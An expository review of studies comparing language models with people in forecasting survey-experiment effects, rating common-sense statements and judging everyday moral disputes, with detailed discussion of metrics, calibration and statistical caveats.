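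GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (SD), about a twentieth of the typical spread in people's outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings, by contrast, was unrelated to its errors.

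Vivalt asked the model to predict the effect directly, without simulating any participants. The result shows that a model can estimate how people will respond, but not whether it can answer as they would. Recall of published results can't explain much of the accuracy unless the date checks failed for many papers.

### The right order and the wrong size

Although GPT-4 was good at telling strong treatments from weak ones, it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. As with the stretched moral ratings, the correlation doesn't register this error. Here are four invented texts about the bag fee, with effects in points:

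| Text | Real effect | Predicted effect | Error | Error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's appeal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The cost of clearing blocked drains | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Litter in the city's rivers | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A promise to spend the fee on parks | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The model ranks the texts perfectly, and r is exactly 1, but its errors are as large as if it had predicted that no text would change anyone's mind. The city could use these predictions to pick the best text, but not to decide whether that text is worth printing.

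Shao and colleagues calculated that the mean squared error of GPT-4's predictions was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When they shrank the predictions, using a factor estimated from the other studies in the archive, the reduction rose to 66%. Most of the error therefore came from the scale of the predictions, which past experiments were enough to correct.

Shao and colleagues also tested how often a prediction was demonstrably within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, fewer than the 72 that always predicting zero would pass. Predicting zero does well here because many real effects are very small. But GPT-4 also passed on 16 comparisons where a prediction of zero failed. A model with equally noisy predictions and no real response to the texts would be expected to pass about 1.6 of these, so GPT-4 had clearly learned something about what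 changes people's responses.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found inflated effects in a different set of studies. They repeated 156 psychology experiments from leading journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Replication rates were also significantly lower for experiments on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics, so the overall rates are a poor guide to moral questions. And since the experiments came from published papers, the models' training data may have included some of the results.

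The models produced effects two to three times as large as the human ones. They also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of cases where the original experiment had found none. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models may exaggerate effects or that their answers may contain less noise.

If a model's answers vary less than people's, a small difference could become statistically significant and look larger than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose two versions of a story differ by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, with 100 answers to each. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.21, so a difference of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. If a model gives the same two averages but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the difference becomes statistically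 significant. Its standardised size, the difference divided by the standard deviation, also grows from 0.07 to 0.33, even though the model predicts the shift in averages exactly.

Cui and colleagues measured effects with Fisher's Z, which is calculated from a correlation and so also grows when answers vary less. Part of the inflation they found may therefore come from models giving overly uniform answers. That can't explain the inflation in the *Nature* archive, because the reanalysis measured both predicted and real effects against the spread of human answers. GPT-4's predictions overstated how far the texts would move people, possibly because a model processes every word of a text that a paid survey participant may only skim.

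Language models don't always show this doubling. When Vivalt fitted a line relating reported effects to forecasts, the slopes for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were between 0.86 and 0.90, where a slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average. The newer models may be better calibrated, or asking for the effect directly may help. Vivalt's results can't separate these explanations, because both the models and the method differ from those in the *Nature* study.

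### Centaur: training on the participants' answers

GPT-4 learned about people from ordinary text, whereas Centaur (2025) is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), Centaur could closely predict responses in experiments that were not in its training data. Its developers hope it will contribute to a "unified theory of cognition", because how it organises information might reveal something about how people do.

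Critics object that a good prediction doesn't reveal how people arrive at their answers. The essay in Nautilus compares Centaur to a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the hands of an analog clock but works quite differently inside. People and language models probably differ in memory, since people forget the exact wording of a sentence almost at once, while a model can keep thousands of words available. The linguists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen found that, until 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched people's reading times better. Among the more powerful models since then, those that predict better match reading times worse, apparently because they underestimate how hard some sentences are for a reader with limited memory.

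This is a serious problem for Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less if Centaur is used only as a record of people's answers, which can be accurate however the model produces them. But a model that works differently from people will probably make mistakes that people wouldn't. On the reworded scenarios, for example, Centaur made no moral distinction between shaming an elder and shaving him.

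Training on human answers can still help with survey experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. For studies absent from the training set, they report a 36% improvement in how well their best model's predictions matched human responses. Because the training data also came from social science experiments, the new studies were probably closer to it than the reworded moral scenarios were to Centaur's training data.

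### Predicting a change and sharing an opinion

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose support for the bag fee rises from 55 to 58 among real participants and from 75 to 78 among simulated ones. The model has predicted the effect exactly but overestimated support by 20 points. A good score on the *Nature* archive therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can accurately estimate what most Americans think about the topics in the experiments.

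Although GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely tracked people's, the GPT-3.5 model that Lippert and colleagues tested was almost useless at forecasting the results of their experiment. At least in weaker models, predicting how people usually judge an act is a separate ability from predicting what would change their answers.

A model can predict what will spread an opinion without holding that opinion. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley observes that a model may refuse to write such posts and still help someone choose the most effective ones from a list.

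A correct average can also hide differences between people. GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Predicting individuals is harder still. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins, models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

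An experiment about consensus shows that a model can match one result and miss another. Researchers told American participants that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. This raised participants' estimates of how much others support climate action by 0.351 SD, but barely changed their own intentions to speak up about it (0.007 SD). Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving each simulated person a real participant's earlier answers. The model recognised the experiment in all 20 checks, but never gave the published percentage when they asked for it without a simulated person.

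Sonnet 5.5 matched the small effect on intentions, at 0.028 SD. Its effect on beliefs about other people was 0.065 SD, less than a fifth of the human effect. It got the pattern of change roughly right, with larger changes among people who had underestimated support by more. All five models that answered these questions produced a smaller average change than people did. Shao and colleagues singled out this outcome after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. If the result holds, researchers should be careful about using simulated participants to study how people react when they learn that most others agree with them.

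## Common-sense statements rated by 2,046 people

Two researchers measured how much people agree on common sense and found much less agreement than the name suggests. Common sense supposedly consists of things nearly everyone accepts, such as that plants need light and hot stoves burn, so it ought to be easier for a language model than forecasting an experiment. Developers usually test it with multiple-choice questions that each have one official answer, assuming that people agree on the answers.

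### How common is common sense?

For *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, published in January 2024, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania collected 4,407 short claims that might count as common sense. In September 2022, they paid 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate 50 randomly chosen claims each. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from Watts's research group, explains that these two answers have four possible combinations, such as agreeing with a claim but expecting most others to reject it.

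Whiting and Watts wanted to know how many beliefs people share, as well as how popular each belief is. Whiting told Penn Today that in their measure, pq common sense, p is a share of the population and q is a share of the claims. For example, if ten people rate four claims, and the largest group that gives the same responses to the same two claims has six members, then p is 60% when q is 50%. If people shared most of their common-sense beliefs, p would stay high as q grew.

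In the real data, p falls quickly. According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Ruomeng Liu's 2024 slides summarising the paper, only about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. These figures come from a sample of 50 claims and rest partly on predicted answers, because having everyone rate every claim would take nine million ratings. Whiting and Watts trained a statistical program on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict the rest. The program tended to overestimate agreement, so the true shares are probably lower.

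The measure is demanding, though. If 82% of people give the most common response to each of 13 claims (just over a quarter of 50), and each person's responses are independent, only 0.82¹³, or about 8%, give the most common response to all 13. The result is therefore compatible with large majorities on individual claims. But hardly anyone holds the full set of majority views, so a model can't learn common sense by imitating one typical person.

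Agreement depended mostly on the claim and was highest for plain factual claims about the physical world. Liu lists technology and natural science among the subjects with more shared common sense, and philosophy and religion among those with less. CSSLab's *How "Common" is Common Sense?* reports that participants overestimated how many others would agree with claims about religion but were almost exactly right, on average, about technical ones. Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on a participant's common sense, but people who were better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher.

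### A model as one more respondent

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 assistant-trained models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements. They argue that a benchmark's official answers are a poor standard for common sense. In audits they cite, independent annotators often disagreed about the answers to existing benchmarks, and relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A high score may therefore show only that a model agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

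Nguyen and colleagues therefore scored the models against majority labels. An average of 23 people had rated each statement, and its label was the majority answer, with ties counted as agreement. The researchers asked the model the two questions in separate chats, told it to begin with yes or no, and counted the more probable answer.

A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own opinion matches the majority label. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts what most people think, whatever it answered for itself. The overall score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

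commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A model's combined score is the geometric mean of its consensus and awareness scores. A model with 85% consensus and 75% awareness gets √(0.85 × 0.75), or 79.8%, slightly below the ordinary average of 80%. The gap widens as the two scores move apart, so a model can't fully make up for holding unusual opinions by being good at predicting other people's.

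These are the scores of eight of the models, in percent:

| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
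| Falcon-7B | June 2023 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Flan-T5-Small | October 2022 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

The median participant scored 79.4% by the same calculation. To compare a model with a participant, the researchers rescored the model on the 50 statements that participant had rated. In these comparisons, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median participant. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of participants.

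A model can score higher than the median participant and still be a poor record of consensus. Any one person holds some minority opinions, so the median score is well below 100%. A good record would give the majority's answer even where a typical person doesn't, but Mixtral-8x22B wrongly predicted the majority's answer on 16% of the statements.

Scores in the sixties are worse than they look, because a program could probably get one by agreeing with every statement. Falcon-7B scored 66.3% overall, 72.6% on statements of fact, and 57.0% on figures of speech, while Flan-T5-Small scored 34.2%, 28.0%, and 43.7%. The two models' scores add up to between 100% and 101% on the full set of statements and on each of the 12 subsets Nguyen and colleagues reported. The simplest explanation is that one model answers yes to nearly everything and the other answers no. If so, about two-thirds of the majority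 labels are "agree", and a program that always agreed would score about 66%. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet scored below that baseline, at about 61%, and the best model scored only 16 points above the baseline.

### Size, popularity and other benchmarks

Larger models did better within most families. Across 23 models in six families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a commonsensicality score 8.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). The effect was strongest for Flan-T5. LLaMA-2 was an exception: its versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 75.0%, 46.5% and 63.5%. Size is a poor predictor of scores between families. For example, Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters and probably had far less training data than recent models, slightly outscored Falcon-180B.

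The researchers also compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two randomly chosen models and pick the better answer. Across the 24 models with a rating, the correlation with commonsensicality was 0.22 (95% confidence interval -0.21 to 0.57), so the data show no clear link but can't rule out a moderate one. GPT-5 had the highest user rating of the 24 but only a middling commonsensicality score.

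Commonsensicality scores also had no clear link with scores on OpenBookQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions written around simple facts, such as that a magnet attracts certain metals. GPT-4o matched the official answer on 96.6% of questions and OLMo-7B on 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet their commonsensicality scores were 75.2% and 72.7%. These scores are probably close because a yes-or-no test in which most answers are probably yes does little to separate a capable model from a weak one. It is less likely that two models so far apart in ability have nearly the same grasp of common sense.

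Capable models may also score lower on consensus because they reject statements that have exceptions. GPT-5 ranked 11th of the 35 models for predicting people's opinions (awareness) but 25th for agreeing with them (consensus). GPT-4o's written explanations suggest this reason. Some of its answers rejected the statement that people open a window when they feel hot, because others might turn on a fan or the air conditioning. It also rejected the statement that people starting a new job do what the job requires, because this isn't true of everyone. Most people accept such statements as rough generalisations despite the exceptions.

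These are only a few examples, and GPT-4o answered yes to the same statements on other attempts. But if the explanation is right, the consensus score partly measures how strictly a model reads a sentence, and the awareness score is a better measure of what the model has stored about people. The majority label also records what most people believe, whether or not it is true, so a model loses a point of consensus when it correctly rejects a popular misconception.

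### Reading probabilities as shares of a population

Matching majority labels doesn't show whether a model can distinguish near-unanimous agreement from a narrow majority. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a population. If a model answered yes with a probability of 0.7, they treated that as 70% of the population saying yes. When a company didn't reveal enough of its model's probabilities, the researchers asked the model the same question between 23 and 50 times and counted the answers.

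They then scored every statement in the human population and in each simulated one:

statement score = √((2L − 1) × A)

Here L is the consensus level, and A is the share of respondents who correctly predict the majority's answer. The term 2L − 1 rescales the consensus level so that an even split becomes 0 and unanimity becomes 1.

One statement reads "Experience is imperative to run a country." Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed (86%) and 21 thought most others would (95%), so its score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. In GPT-3.5's simulated population, 95% agreed but only 40% expected most others to, for a score of √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60%.

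Across all 4,407 statements, scores from the best simulated populations (Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B) correlated with human scores at 0.41 to 0.43. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for GPT-4o. Five models showed no significant correlation.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because each statement had only about 23 raters, and a different 23 would have produced somewhat different scores. To measure this variation, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and scored the statements separately in each. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60 on average. This is how well one small group of Americans predicts another, so 0.60 is a much fairer standard for a model than 1.

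Comparing the best models' 0.43 with the 0.60 between halves of the human sample slightly favors the models. Each half supplied only 11 or 12 raters per statement, while the models were compared with the scores of all the participants, which are steadier. The usual formula for the effect of doubling a sample puts the reliability of the full human scores at about 0.75 (2 × 0.60 / 1.60). A model that knew the true population scores could then expect a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87. The formula is only approximate for scores like these, but it suggests that the best models were further from the ceiling than the original comparison implies.

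Most of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, although human answers to these statements often split fairly evenly. Many models did badly because of this overconfidence. A simulated population that is unanimous about nearly everything can't show which statements people agree on more. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that assistant training causes the overconfidence, which would fit the *SimBench* results on the most divided questions.

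These correlations may understate how well models can estimate how far people agree, because the researchers did not ask the models to state a percentage. Jang and colleagues got much better results on opinion surveys by asking a model to describe the whole distribution of responses than by sampling its answers. The models also make different errors. A regression that combined all 35 explained 36% of the variation in human scores on statements held out from the fitting (a correlation of about 0.60), while the best single model explained 17%. Setting the regression's weights requires human ratings, so this method still needs some survey data.

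Some models also differed from people in which kinds of statement they rated as common sense. People's scores were 9.4 points higher for facts than for opinions, and people agreed more about literal statements than about figures of speech. But in the population simulated by Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, figures of speech such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth" scored 3.7 points higher than literal statements such as a remark about low-paid jobs. The researchers couldn't explain this, though they suggested that the model's training text may have contained too many abstract sayings.

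### How firm the majority labels are

The models' and participants' scores both depend on labels that come from small groups. Twelve of the 21 people (57%) who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it, so its majority label is "agree". But the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 21), or about 11 points, so the true share could easily be below half. Even if exactly 57% of the population agrees, a new group of 21 would produce the opposite label about one time in four.

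The risk falls steeply as agreement grows. This is the chance that 23 randomly chosen raters produce the wrong label:

| True share on the majority side | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 55% | 31% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 80% | less than 0.1% |

Wrong labels therefore cluster among the statements where people disagree most, and a model that correctly predicts the majority view on a mislabeled statement is marked wrong. But wrong labels can't account for most of the models' errors. Chance would explain all of Mixtral-8x22B's wrong predictions only if every statement split the population 60 to 40, and the typical statement had much more support than that. The median human statement score was 70%, which is what a statement gets if, for example, 79% of people agree with it and 85% correctly predict that most people will.

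Small groups also give participants an advantage over the models, because each participant's own vote helps decide the label. If a statement divides the population evenly and 22 other people have rated it, those 22 will tie about 17% of the time, and the participant's vote will then decide the label. The participant therefore matches the label about 58% of the time, while a model, whose vote isn't counted, would match it 50% of the time. The advantage almost disappears when a large majority of people would give a statement the same rating.

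Nguyen and colleagues checked this by counting each model's answer as one more vote. Most models gained between one and two points, and their ranking hardly changed. Mixtral-8x22B rose from 82.3% to 83.6% and GPT-5 from 75.7% to 77.0%. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 78.4% to 79.7%, which would put it just above the median participant's original score. The advantage is real but too small to explain why so many models scored below the median participant.

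### The prompt, the statements and the sample

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. The models received only the question in the main test, but in an extra test the researchers told three models that they were independent participants in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's commonsensicality rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, which would put it above the median participant. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.5 points. GPT-3.5 dropped from 76.8% to 63.7%, which is probably lower than it would have scored by always answering yes.

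On the population test, the same instruction raised GPT-4o's correlation with people from 0.13 to 0.20 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.33 to 0.09. Adding this one paragraph shifted the three models' commonsensicality scores by between 1.5 and 13 points, so the finding that 25 of 35 models fall below the median depends partly on the prompt. For instance, GPT-4o scores almost as high as the best model when it is given the survey instruction.

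The choice of statements also lowers agreement. Only some, such as "A ball is round," resemble what people usually call common sense. The collection includes 709 aphorisms from books and 668 claims from political campaign emails, one of which describes abolishing the police as an extreme Democratic position. Raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements as opinions. Some statements are fragments that make little sense alone, such as "We should sign up for the mailing list," or garbled sentences about the motives of people called Max and Sam, taken from a database. As with the confusing moral scenarios, disagreement about such items is weak evidence of what people believe.

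Most models did better on easier material. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, scored 86.2% on statements of fact, 80.2% on opinions and 78.5% on figures of speech. Models were also most likely to give different answers for themselves and for most people when rating aphorisms, as 19 of the 35 did on "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way". An overall score therefore depends on how many proverbs and slogans the test contains, and a test of only simple physical facts would probably make both people and models look more sensible.

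The participants were English speakers, almost all living in the United States, and 62% had at least a four-year college degree. Half were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans. Education and politics made little difference to individual scores, so these imbalances may not matter much for plain facts, though they could change the labels on political claims. The concentration in one country is a more serious problem because the second question referred to "most people" without specifying which people. American participants may have pictured other Americans, while a model drew on text from around the world, so the model could lose points for an answer that was correct about a different population.

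The models are also old, with only GPT-5 among the 35 released after June 2024. We can't assume its successors would get the same result, particularly since the researchers told it to leave out any explanation or reasoning. Its score of 75.7% does show that a newer and more popular model doesn't necessarily score higher on this test. Repeating the test on current models would require some new human ratings, because Nguyen and colleagues put their data online, and developers may since have collected it as training text.

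## Everyday disputes on which people disagree

People are more likely to ask for advice about disputes that divide opinion than about acts that nearly everyone judges alike. For example, a woman's brother asks her to help with his graduate school fees, and she refuses because she has two children, though she could afford to pay. Some people will say she is in the wrong and others will defend her. A good record of common judgment should show that split as well as the more popular answer. The earlier test of common-sense statements suggested that models are bad at this, because most of them gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

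Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models with people on 1,618 everyday disputes. They started from 22,451 posts written between July and December 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Each reply gives a verdict and a reason. The team kept the 98.6% of replies that either blamed or cleared the narrator, and counted these as "unacceptable" and "acceptable" respectively.

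### Disguising the posts

Models learn from a lot of Reddit text, so a model might recognise a post and repeat the forum's verdict. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell every post without the forum's jargon and layout. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 for each dilemma.

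The filter tests whether a text sounds like the forum, but a model could fail to recognise the style and still have been trained on the case. The dates offer better protection against this, because Russo and colleagues note in the first version of the paper, from 2025, that the posts appeared after the GPT models' training cutoff.

The retelling also reduced a bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the models matched the commenters well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12 (identical distributions score 0). When over 90% blamed the narrator, the divergence exceeded 0.35. With the retold versions, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14 respectively.

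But the commenters had judged the original posts, and the models judged the retellings. Russo and colleagues showed 100 people either the original or the retelling and found that both groups understood the facts in much the same way, with 86% to 92% agreement. They didn't ask whether the two groups would reach the same verdict. Forum posts are normally in the first person, while the team's published retellings are in the third. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) reports that changing the point of view of such dilemmas reversed 24.3% of the verdicts of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while superficial edits reversed 7.5%. Some of the mismatch between models and commenters may therefore come from the retelling.

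### Measuring the gap

Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it. They then calculated

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

Suppose 60% of people say that the woman may refuse to pay her brother's fees, and 95% of a model's answers are that she may. The majority label matches, but Δ is 0.35. For a question with two options, Δ equals the total variation distance.

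OpenAI's models came closest to the commenters, with average differences of 0.23 for o1, 0.24 for o3-mini and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both off by 0.29, and the other five models by 0.31 to 0.34. A panel that drew its answers from all the models did slightly better than any one of them, at 0.22. Telling the models to answer as forum users of particular ages and genders didn't help. The average difference was 0.29 with those profiles, and 0.27 when the team inferred the profiles, including political leaning, from the commenters' past Reddit activity.

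The models did well where at least 90% of commenters agreed and worse as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, the average difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when people largely agree.

### How much of the decline is automatic

As in the examples of the diary and the unwanted gift, a respondent that always gives the majority answer is further off when people disagree more, so some decline is automatic. The table compares this respondent with one that knows nothing and splits its answers evenly on every question, using the midpoint of each range of consensus levels.

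| Consensus among commenters | Δ when always giving the majority answer | Δ when always splitting answers 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The five ranges contain almost equal numbers of dilemmas (323 or 324), so both invented respondents would average about 0.25. The best single models scored 0.23 to 0.25, which a model could have scored without encoding anything about the disputes. The results by consensus level show that the models did encode something, because they made their smallest errors where people agree most, which is where tossing a coin would produce the largest errors.

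On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' error of 0.34 is lower than the 0.45 of a respondent that always gives the majority answer, so their answers must have varied somewhat. A model could get an error of 0.34 by splitting its answers 89 to 11 where people split 55 to 45. The models do perform worse on divided dilemmas, but the decline is less steep than a single fixed answer would produce, so it is weak evidence that models understand contested cases less well than clear ones.

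The models also sometimes sided with the minority. The team repeated the test at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable wording and so give nearly the same answer every time. A model that always gave the majority's answer would still have differed from the human responses by about 0.25 on average. The actual differences ranged from 0.29 for o1 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the excess must come from dilemmas on which the model gave the less popular answer.

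The 2025 version of the paper adds that, when a model settled on one answer to a divided dilemma, the answer was usually "acceptable". Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, found the same tendency in five models, which judged 847 posts from the same forum more leniently than the commenters did. It is harder to say how lenient Russo's models were, because the two versions of Russo's paper give opposite figures for the commenters. The first reports that 63% of judgments cleared the narrator and 27% blamed her, and the second reverses these percentages.

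### Fewer values

Each model also wrote a short reason for its verdict. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the moral values that people and models mentioned, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty, family and privacy. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. If all 60 values were equally common, any ten would make up about 17%.

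Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's, and care for 12.7% compared with 3.9%. The difference looks smaller when measured by normalised entropy within each dilemma, at 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because about 32 strangers wrote the human reasons for each dilemma, whereas a model repeatedly answered the same formal request for a concise explanation. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't produce the range of reasons found in a crowd, though the model might list the rarer reasons if asked for them.

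### Giving the model other people's priorities

Russo and colleagues tried to widen the range with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps.

1. Count how often human commenters mention each of the 60 values, which gives an overall list of shares, G₀.
2. For each topic t, such as family or work, draw an adjusted list from Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of shares that add up to 1, and a larger α keeps each topic closer to the overall list.
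3. Draw a small profile of weighted values from the topic's list, and tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone.
4. Repeat with a new profile for each human judgment, then count the verdicts.

A profile that gives most weight to family and solidarity might lead the model to a verdict against the woman who won't pay her brother's fees, while one that stresses autonomy and child welfare might lead to a verdict in her favor. The profiles contain no information about how people judged this dilemma.

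The average difference from people fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The ten most common values now made up 51.3% of mentions. Profiles built from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six domains such as fairness and loyalty, did not improve the results.

These results are almost too good, since they would mean that the method matches the commenters as closely as a second group of commenters could. Two random groups of 32 people from the same population would differ by chance by about 0.10 on an evenly divided question and 0.04 on one with 95% consensus, or about 0.08 averaged over the five ranges in the table. Always predicting a 50–50 split would also score 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The team tried five values of α, with average errors from 8.0 to 18.2 percentage points, and kept the best one, apparently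 choosing it on the same dilemmas used to test the method.

A test on 300 new dilemmas is a better guide. There the average difference still fell by more than half, from 0.24 to 0.11. This suggests that a model can produce both sides' verdicts when given different priorities. But the priorities came from thousands of human comments, so the method can't measure how much information about the split the model itself contains.

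### Asking about the spread directly

A simpler approach is to ask the model how people would divide on a question, which Jang and colleagues found worked better than sampling the model's answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an example from travel. When researchers repeatedly asked a model to name one destination, they learned little beyond its most common answer. When they asked once for a whole distribution, the model listed 34 or 35 destinations with a probability for each.

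Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of recovering a response distribution, using the 144 original and reworded moral scenarios from their study of wording. The main methods were:

- **Repeated sampling.** Ask for a rating 500 times and count the answers.
- **Stated proportions.** Ask once what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings from -4 to 4.
- **Stated mean and spread.** Ask for the average human rating and its standard deviation, then draw a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale.

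They also averaged the distributions from the second and third methods. The table gives the total variation distance from the human distribution, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The last two rows come from an international survey described below.

| Model and questions | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Stated mean and spread | Average of the two stated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
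| GPT-3.5 Turbo, moral scenarios | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral scenarios | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3-32B, moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5, moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1, family survey | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, family survey | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model. For GPT-5, stating the proportions halved the error. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B did better with two numbers than with nine, and Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The drawback of the bell curve is that it has only one peak. If half of a population rates an act -3 and the other half rates it 3, the curve peaks at the average, 0, which nobody chose. To account for this, Dillion and colleagues tried a longer prompt that also asked about the shape of the distribution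 and any second peak, but its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the mean and spread alone.

The test on moral scenarios is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because the repeated prompt asked only for a rating, while the other prompts asked the model to imagine a sample of human participants. We have no reason to expect 500 of the model's own ratings to reproduce the range of human opinion.

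### A survey of 32 countries

The survey data allow a fairer comparison. The 36 family questions mentioned earlier come from the 2022 round of the International Social Survey Programme, which interviews national samples in many countries. For repeated sampling, Dillion and colleagues told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant from the sample, but the method still did badly. Pooled over all 32 countries, about 52 in 100 of GPT-4.1's answers would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. For the proportions the model stated, the figure was 13 in 100.

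The data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, so neither could have memorized these results. But this was the survey's fifth round on the subject, and both models' training data may have included information about earlier rounds.

The advantage held within individual countries as well as in the pooled sample. On a related measure that also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale, one of the stated methods or their average gave the best match in all 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 30 for Llama.

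In the other two countries, Llama did best when it imitated real participants. The researchers described 500 people per country to the model, including their age, education, religion and work, and asked how each would answer. Overall, this method had an error of 0.37, which was lower than repeated sampling but higher than asking Llama for the proportions. The model's answers for individuals correlated only weakly with their real answers (r = 0.28). As with the forum personas, a few demographic facts were not enough to restore the variety of real opinion.

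Newer work supports the main result. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on a large set of psychology experiments. In the vast majority of them, the distribution Gemini 3.1 Pro stated was closer to the human one than its ten repeated answers were. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models also did better when asked for a distribution. The main exceptions were models trained on behavioural data. Centaur, for example, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for a distribution. It was trained on individual choices, which may have kept its answers varied without teaching it to describe a population.

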